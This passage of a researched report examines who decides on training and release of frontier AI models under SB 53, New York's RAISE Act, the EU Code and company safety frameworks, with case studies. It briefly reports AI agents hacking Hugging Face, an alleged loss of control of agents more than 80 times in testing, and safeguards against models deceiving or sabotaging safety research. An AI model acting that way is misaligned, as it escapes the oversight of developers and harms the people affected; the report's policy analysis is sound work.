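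SB 53 makes the published framework enforceable. If a company promised there that no model would be released without the testers' approval, breaking that promise could cost it up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For the smallest company covered, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the penalty section doesn't give courts the power to block a release.

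The company can also change its framework. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the law doesn't clearly require publication before the change takes effect. An executive could perhaps drop a testing rule, release the model and explain the change three weeks later. A court might reject that reading of the law, because the company also has to comply with the framework it has published.

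A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment for models in use inside the company. Summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. They are confidential, and the office has no power to object to them, but officials may learn about a dangerous model months before the public does.

According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft would have required yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030, of each company's compliance with its own safety protocols. Testers could have told an auditor that executives had ignored a procedure. The final law only requires a company to describe its approach to using outside assessors and summarise how far they were involved.

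### Protection for staff who assess risk

SB 53 deals most directly with safety staff in its whistleblower protections. These cover any employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which includes most capability testers and could include a compliance officer. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

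Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This gives researchers two parts of standing, access to leaders and some job security, but not authority over a launch. The directors might not see a report for three months, and a dispute about a release might last only a few days.

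The protection also requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A tester who only thinks a model needs two more weeks of testing probably wouldn't qualify, unless the framework had promised those two weeks.

### New York's RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A researcher could have cited the ban in an argument about a launch. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She objected in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and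 Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. Another law firm, Davis Polk, says the main duty of large developers is to implement, publish and follow a framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it hasn't yet applied to any release.

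New York could still require more of companies than California does, because the amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules as well as enforce them. The department's cybersecurity rules already require banks and insurers to appoint a chief information security officer. The department might try to require a similar post at AI companies, though the law doesn't oblige it to.

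### How the EU Code divides responsibility

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", its term for severe risks on a large scale. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, although following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

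Commitment 8 of the Code is about who is responsible for what. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, summarises it as a duty to define, assign and document responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, counts five levels, starting with the board or another independent body and then the executives. The Code distinguishes four kinds of responsibility:

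- Oversight means supervising how the company manages the risks, which is a job for a board committee or an independent body.
- Ownership means managing the risks, and it belongs to the executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- Support and monitoring means helping those executives and checking on them, including by assessing risks. It belongs to a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
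- Assurance means advising the board on whether the whole system works, and it usually comes from internal auditors or outside assessors.

Companies don't have to adopt this exact arrangement, but the Code presumes that those that do have met the requirement. If the holder of OpenAI's new post of vice-president of research and safety runs research, OpenAI would have to give the monitoring job to another executive to benefit from the presumption.

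Another measure requires the company to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI executives reportedly kept refusing the Superalignment team's requests for chips, and the team had no such rule to cite. A similar team could cite this one today if its work counted as managing the risks of a model covered by the Act.

These provisions come closer than anything in SB 53 to creating the powerful risk officers that Ellul and Yerramilli studied at banks. But they give independence to one executive, who could be a lawyer, rather than to the researchers who run the tests. A company can also copy the structure easily, because METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has put a sample framework for the Code in the public domain, including a section on allocating responsibility. A well-written section on responsibility is therefore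 weak evidence of how a company works in practice.

The Code also allows companies to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Development includes training, which SB 53 leaves out. If the risks are not acceptable, the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead.

The company defines "acceptable" itself, but it must justify the definition in its framework and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. An executive can still judge a risk acceptable when the testers disagree, but may have to defend that judgement to a regulator who has read the company's criteria.

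### The three sets of rules compared

| Does it require... | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from 2027) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| a named role? | No | No | Partly: the company must assign set responsibilities but chooses the job titles |
| independence? | No, though it bans retaliation against risk staff who report dangers | No | Partly: the model arrangement separates risk monitoring from research and product |
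| resources? | No | No | Yes |
| a stop rule? | Only if the company's framework has one | Only if the company's framework has one | Yes, but the company sets the criteria |
| a description of procedures? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the five-step authority scale, SB 53 and the RAISE Act guarantee testers no more than step 2, being consulted. A company can hardly comply without test results, but it doesn't have to ask the testers whether to release the model. The EU Code comes close to step 3, a written recommendation, because the company must base its decision on a documented risk assessment, but that assessment doesn't have to include the testers' own advice. None of the three guarantees step 4, a veto that executives can overrule.

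The laws set minimum requirements. If a company's own framework gives its testers a veto, California law requires the company to respect that veto until it changes the framework. The framework's wording can therefore matter more to researchers than the statute's.

### One model, from test result to published report

Suppose a tester finds that a new model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen. The company falls under SB 53, has signed the EU Code, and defines a "high" level of biological risk in its framework.

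Someone first has to decide whether the result counts as "high". SB 53 requires the company to describe how it sets and assesses such thresholds, but doesn't require it to let the tester apply them. The tester's finding doesn't bind anyone at this point, so an executive could order another test or conclude that the novice would have failed in a real laboratory.

If the company accepts that the model is "high", what it must do next depends on the framework's wording. A sentence such as "we will not deploy a high-risk model without safeguard X" is binding, so releasing the model without that safeguard would be a violation. "Leadership will consider appropriate safeguards" would let the executive release the model after considering them. The finding has the most legal force at this point, and company lawyers may well have helped write the sentence.

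The executive could now add the safeguard, delay the launch, change the framework or risk the penalty. The EU Code makes the last two options harder because the company must also judge the remaining risk acceptable under criteria that the AI Office can read, though the company still makes that judgement itself.

SB 53 requires the company to publish a risk summary when it releases a model. The company can remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety if it explains why, but it can't make a materially false statement about the risk. An executive who has overruled the tester therefore can't simply publish that the model passed. The EU Code also requires the company to submit a fuller report to the AI Office before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

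So the tester's finding could prevent a release only if the company had already published a firm rule and accepted that the finding triggered it. Otherwise the law mostly affects what the company has to disclose.

### The Midas Project's allegations

The first public dispute under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused the company of breaking the law. The framework called for extra safeguards to stop such models from behaving deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

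OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It had no definitive test for this ability, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence on severe risks. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

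OpenAI says its internal experts agreed that the safeguards weren't necessary, so the allegation isn't evidence that executives overruled researchers. It does show how much it matters who interprets the framework, because the company released the model under its own interpretation and a court could have disagreed only afterwards.

The second set of allegations came in September. OpenAI had published a separate compliance document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, for GPT-5.6 itself or for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident in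 its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements.

OpenAI had tested these models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control. The lack of tiers for loss of control may have practical consequences, because each tier commits OpenAI to particular safeguards. A researcher who believed a model belonged in the top tier for loss of control could demand those safeguards only if the company assigned the model that tier.

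Public reports show no SB 53 penalty resulting from either set of allegations, and no sign that any of the four launches was withdrawn because of them. Even if a court counted each of the four missing tiers as a separate violation for each of the three later launches, the maximum penalty would be $12 million. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the law's requirements a low floor because a company chooses its own safety plan and can change it.

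### Enforcement so far

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, state officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier, stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, said Newsom should have chosen the earlier bill.

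The attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated anyway. Around the end of September, his office served a subpoena on OpenAI and said it was also monitoring whether the wider industry was complying with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing models despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain them. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

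California's suit against OpenAI rests on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, so the state might still use a breach of SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim. The state is also seeking a court order to stop the risky activities, which could affect testing and training far more directly than a $1 million penalty. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The court hasn't ruled on the allegations.

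Enforcement in Europe is even more recent. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act only in August 2026, a year after those providers' duties began.

California has obtained more from OpenAI by negotiating than through SB 53. Bonta's office, which supervises charities, secured safety concessions before letting OpenAI restructure in October 2025, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). One concession required OpenAI's nonprofit foundation to add a director who didn't also sit on the for-profit company's board. Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety research, took the seat in September 2026. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* dismissed the appointment as the bare minimum, because nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sat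 on both boards. The agreement also let a safety committee of the foundation's board halt a model's release, which is more power than any of the three sets of rules gives safety researchers.

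## Who decides according to the companies' own documents

The laws leave the final decision on a release to the company, so safety researchers' formal power comes only from the company's own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a compliance framework, written to meet their legal duties, and an older, voluntary safety framework, which contains most of the detail about who approves a model.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

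OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its EU framework. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds enough safeguards. A model within that level "may be approved" for further development and internal use. The framework doesn't name who judges what is acceptable or who gives the approval. OpenAI uses recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group to help record why it accepted a risk, but only "as available and appropriate".

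The Safety Advisory Group can propose updates to OpenAI's framework, as can the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates the framework needs. OpenAI presents material changes to a safety committee of its nonprofit foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publishes them within 30 days. Lawyers and compliance staff also review whether the people managing risk are following the framework.

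At OpenAI, the legal department manages the text that California can enforce, while safety leaders have the right to propose changes. OpenAI's reorganisation in the summer of 2026 unsettled two of the posts with that right, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, and the right is of little use while a post is vacant.

OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B of its voluntary framework for details of how it decides on deployment. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. AiNews describes the group as internal safety leaders who can recommend deployment, ask for stronger protections or delay a launch. The company's leaders are expected to follow the group's guidance but keep the final say, so a delay presumably lasts only as long as they accept it. This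 arrangement is step 3 on the authority scale, a required recommendation. The Future of Life Institute reads the rule the same way, and its main recommendation on decision-making at OpenAI in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) is to "remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group".

Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation can overrule the company's leaders and halt a release. That power belongs to directors, so a researcher who wanted a release halted this way would have to persuade them.

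The Preparedness Framework also covers training. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, said that OpenAI hadn't specified how it would respond to a Critical model. It also argued that OpenAI relied too heavily on tests of behaviour, since a model that misbehaved very rarely could pass them all and still cause a disaster later.

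In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face hack and early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company had already begun requiring monitoring of every token (a word or part of a word) when its most capable models undergo reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Constantin reports that this adds about 20% to the computing cost. The requirement doesn't change who decides. As of late 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a finished replacement, so it is too early to say whether the Safety Advisory Group will gain or lose power.

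### How Anthropic approves a model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, sets out a longer process built around Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models every three to six months:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees criticise the draft, and usually some trusted outsiders do too.
3. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead.
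4. The two send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that chooses part of the board.

The process changes when Anthropic justifies going ahead by comparing itself with competitors. If the experts find that a new model is dangerous, but a rival already sells one that is just as dangerous, the chief executive might argue that releasing Anthropic's model would add very little to the existing danger. If that argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. If the chief executive and the officer argue instead that Anthropic's safeguards are good enough, they can decide by themselves and tell the board and trust afterwards.

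Anthropic's policy doesn't specify who judges whether a comparison played a major role. If the chief executive and the officer make that judgment, they partly control whether they need anyone else's permission. The board and trust could still object because they receive the report and the criticism either way, though possibly only after the decision.

Anthropic can also release a model between two Risk Reports, in which case the officer's general duty to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions applies. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a dangerous model used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model qualifies.

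Lawyers have no stated role in any of these decisions. The policy mentions legal duties mainly as a reason to remove material from the public version of a report.

### Safety researchers and executives with safety duties

In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. He took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. The July 2026 version of the policy doesn't name the officer, so it doesn't confirm that Kaplan still holds the post.

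If he does, the officer is a senior research executive with safety duties rather than one of the people who run the tests. Kaplan probably understands the test results better than a lawyer would, and he has more influence than any tester. But he shares responsibility for the company's progress and, as a co-founder with a stake in the company, has a financial interest in it. The EU Code's model arrangement assigns risk monitoring to an executive who doesn't run research, partly to avoid this kind of conflict. Anthropic could still fit that model by assigning monitoring to someone else.

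The researchers are therefore at step 3 of the authority scale, because they must supply a written assessment but the officer and chief executive can read it and disagree. The officer is close to step 5 on paper, because the officer has to approve and no executive has a stated right to overrule a refusal. But the policy doesn't explain who appoints the officer or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. If the chief executive can replace the officer, they could quickly get around a refusal.

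OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a similar problem, because its members are safety leaders. A junior tester who thinks a model is dangerous has to convince her manager, who has to convince the group, which has to convince the company's leaders.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test of control than any of these documents would pass. A company must show who can stop a model, and the power to warn or recommend doesn't count. It must name the person, give the date the arrangement began, provide a number that outsiders can measure (such as how many decisions changed after a challenge), and have used the stop or tested it under independent observation. Anthropic's policy gives a post, an effective date and a procedure. The demand for a named person may be too strict, since a company would have to revise its policy whenever that person changed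 jobs, but it could easily publish the name elsewhere.

Anthropic's researchers have other protections. They can report a suspected breach of the policy to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't work for the officer, and when the complaint is about the officer, one of the recipients must be a director. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts that stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. Version 3.4 slightly weakened one protection. Complete Risk Reports used to go to all staff with ordinary clearance. Now they must go to at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a version with minor redactions. Anthropic said that some material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

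### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies have vaguer decision rules. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 leaves approval to internal governance bodies. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which of these bodies, if any, could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. It recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and define who has the authority to decide.

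Under Meta's July 2025 framework, a leadership team makes the final decision. The Future of Life Institute was more worried about whether Meta's researchers could speak freely. It considered the company's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written, but thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to a decision about release. If a tester reported that a model had crossed one of xAI's published thresholds, the company's rules would not require anyone to respond.

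| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Legal or compliance role | Safety researchers' step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | Safety committee of the foundation's board | Oversees changes to the compliance framework and checks that staff follow it | 3 |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, through the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust when comparison with competitors plays a major role | Nobody named | None stated in the voluntary policy | 3 (the officer is at 4 or 5) |
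| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Internal governance bodies | Unclear whether anyone can halt a release without executives | Unclear | 2 or 3 |
| Meta | Unclear | A leadership team | Unclear | Unclear | 2 or 3 |
| xAI | No meaningful safety team found | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 1 or 2 |

The steps in the last column are judgements, and the last three are rough. None of the five companies' published rules clearly puts the people who test models above step 3. The EU Code, the strictest of the legal regimes, goes about as far, so on this point the voluntary frameworks give testers little more than the Code does.

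### How outsiders score the rules

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

Governance had the largest gap between what companies typically promise and the best practice among them. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 75%. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive whose job is to manage risk, three companies scored 25% for mentioning something similar, and the other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored 0%. Stelling and colleagues also found that most of the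 frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

The study checked whether a framework contains a commitment, but didn't assess how good the commitment was or whether anyone kept it, so the low marks don't necessarily mean that the companies handle risk badly. A company with a powerful risk officer would get no credit for the post if it never wrote about it. SaferAI staff had also helped design the ideal they measured the companies against.

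The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies from A+ to F in six areas. The experts used public evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. This was the first time since the index began that xAI didn't answer it. Each company's overall score is the average of its six grades, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
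|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |

The grades for safety frameworks cover decision rules most directly, but those rules are only part of one of the four indicators in that area. The governance grade covers legal structure and whistleblowing, so Anthropic's B for governance may reflect its corporate structure and reporting channels more than who approves a release.

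Panel members could weigh the evidence as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework in February. The index also took its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, so the two assessments aren't fully independent. They at least agree on which company ranks first, and both found that the frameworks often leave unclear who has authority to decide. That finding is easier to trust than the exact grades because anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

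Both sources also predate changes to Anthropic's policy. Stelling and colleagues published before Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026. The institute stopped collecting evidence a month before version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy and six days after OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework.

### The end of unconditional promises to pause

A promise to pause gives researchers' findings an automatic consequence. If a company has promised to stop when a model crosses a threshold before the right safeguards are ready, the tester who detects the crossing has great power even without a veto.

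Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, limited both deployment and development based on a model's level of risk, according to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

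Both companies then added exceptions for competition. According to Williams and Freund, the footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards because of competitors took its broad form in the second version of the policy, in October 2024. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, on conditions that included keeping its safeguards more protective than the industry norm, according to AiNews. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the same revision as bringing "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. Both descriptions could be right, since a company can raise its normal standard and also make exceptions easier.

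Anthropic removed its general promise in February 2026. By summer, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost".

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development and deployment depend on its rivals. It will delay if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or if all its competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. In other cases Anthropic will "strongly consider" pausing, the kind of phrase that Stelling and colleagues criticised.

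Williams and Freund say the change reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and will raise them if competitors raise theirs, or if it is well ahead.

Besides its fear of falling behind, Anthropic had a reason for changing its policy that directly concerns researchers. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to announce it. If a tester's finding would delay her employer by six months, her colleagues would look for flaws in the test, and some of them would sincerely believe they had found one. If the finding only adds a paragraph to a Risk Report, her colleagues are more likely to accept it, but it has much less effect.

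Williams and Freund initially disliked Anthropic's new policy but came to view it more favourably, because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own. For example, they suggested requiring the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability, which would have been a small burden on the company.

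Competition explains the weaker promises better than the law does, although a cautious lawyer may have preferred the new wording. The promises weakened as legal duties arrived, but the dates don't fit a legal explanation well. Anthropic's broader exception and OpenAI's clause both came before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and before SB 53 was signed. The promise that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was in its voluntary policy, outside its SB 53 framework.

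### Why keep two documents?

When Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said it keeps a separate voluntary policy to express what it believes is best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. OpenAI (2026) similarly said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

There is a good argument for keeping these documents voluntary. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of ambitious goals that it says it might miss. If missing one could cost the company a million dollars, its lawyers would probably insist on easier goals. A voluntary document can also cover dangers that the law doesn't define well, such as AI that automates AI research, for which Anthropic's policy has a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies whether or not a model is large enough to fall under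 a particular law.

In some areas, though, the compliance frameworks cover more than the voluntary documents, apparently because the law required it. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks as well as nuclear and radiological weapons, while its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for any of these. Williams and Freund report that version 3.0 of the policy removed the nuclear and radiological risks without an explanation. OpenAI's compliance framework has risk tiers for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the company's Preparedness Framework doesn't assess.

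A less charitable explanation is that the arrangement keeps regulators from enforcing the rules about decisions. OpenAI designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 three months after the Midas Project accused the company of not following the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI released a model without consulting the Safety Advisory Group, the attorney general might have to argue that a one-line reference to Appendix B makes the appendix enforceable. OpenAI could reply that the reference only points readers to more detail. Public reports show no court ruling on the question, and Stelling and colleagues considered it legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

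Anthropic's arrangement could have the same effect. If its chief executive released a model without the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval, the release would break the voluntary policy but might not break SB 53 unless the compliance framework contains the same rule.

The sequence at OpenAI doesn't prove a motive, though it looks suspicious. The EU Code also requires a framework, so writing one document for both jurisdictions would make sense. Anthropic separated its documents before SB 53 took effect and before anyone had accused it of violating the law. It has also asked for stricter regulation of decisions like these. Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring frontier developers to test their most capable models, engage external evaluators and be accountable to the government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the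 plan would let officials stop a release. A company trying mainly to avoid legal control of its decisions would be unlikely to propose that, unless it was confident that no legislature would agree.

The effect on researchers is much the same whatever the motive. The promise that executives will hear them before a release appears mostly in documents that the companies call voluntary. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by copying the Safety Advisory Group's role into the Frontier Governance Framework. Its leaders would lose very little control, because they would be legally required to ask for the group's advice but could still reject it.

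## Who prevailed in actual training and release decisions

Formally, safety researchers can advise against a release but can't stop one. In practice they may have more or less influence than that, because executives can follow advice they are free to reject, or skip a review they promised to hold. Much of the evidence on OpenAI's early decisions comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, in which several of its former leaders testified under oath in the spring of 2026.

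### The safety board and GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran a Deployment Safety Board to review new OpenAI models before release. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No", according to a report by The Verge that techyes (2026) copied. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and the model went through the board anyway.

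Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo but reports a different outcome. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released it without a safety review. Molo asked an expert on nonprofit boards to assume this was true, and it wasn't the expert's job to verify it.

Murati's account deserves more weight because she was describing her own actions under oath. She has since co-founded a competing start-up, which gives her some reason to make Altman look bad. But she called her criticism "completely management related", and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI, but it was ruling on Musk's claims, so the verdict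 doesn't settle what Altman told Murati.

If she is right, the review, which no American law required, went ahead because a senior executive doubted what she had heard and could ask the top lawyer directly. A junior tester who heard the same thing from her manager might have believed it or had nobody to ask. The episode also shows that a legal department can affect safety unintentionally, since an opinion wrongly attributed to it nearly stopped the review before its actual opinion helped to save it.

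The joint safety board didn't always review models before they were used. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports testimony from Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, that GPT-4 was in use in India before the safety board had evaluated it. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account, Microsoft ran the India test without approval and Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors. In winter 2022, he told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one.

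The Indian deployment was among the reasons the directors fired Altman in November 2023. This was an unusually serious consequence for skipping a safety review, but Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

### A week to test GPT-4o

By the spring of 2024, OpenAI had published a safety framework, and GPT-4o was one of the first launches to go through the testing it called for. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed the tests for severe risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. Anonymous employees told the newspaper that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release.

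OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness staff said they had completed the tests but that the company was rethinking its approach. Both accounts can be true, because people can finish every test on a list in a week and still have no time to investigate a strange result.

In this case, the launch date limited what the testers could find, so they had less to object to and nobody had to overrule them. The only outside promise at stake was OpenAI's voluntary commitment to the White House to test its models before release.

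### ChatGPT's adult mode

The strongest objections to a product sometimes come from policy staff rather than technical researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed its vice-president in charge of product policy, who had criticised the company's plan to let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations with adults. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised. She said the discrimination allegation was false.

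In March OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) describes pushback from staff and investors, and a warning from advisers that the feature could become a "suicide coach". OpenAI's age-checking system also made too many mistakes. Martin's *OpenAI Shelves 'Adult Mode' Chatbot Indefinitely, Citing Safety Risks and Strategic Refocus* adds that OpenAI was dropping "side quests" to concentrate on productivity tools, but the article is partly AI-generated and so a weak source.

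The critics got the result they wanted, but one of them, the product policy executive, had already lost her job. A count of staff by role would place her closer to the lobbyists than to the people who test models for dangerous abilities, but her objection was about harm to users. The high error rate also helped the critics, because it was harder to dismiss than a disagreement about taste. Investors' doubts may have mattered more than her objection or the error rate.

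### Claude Mythos Preview

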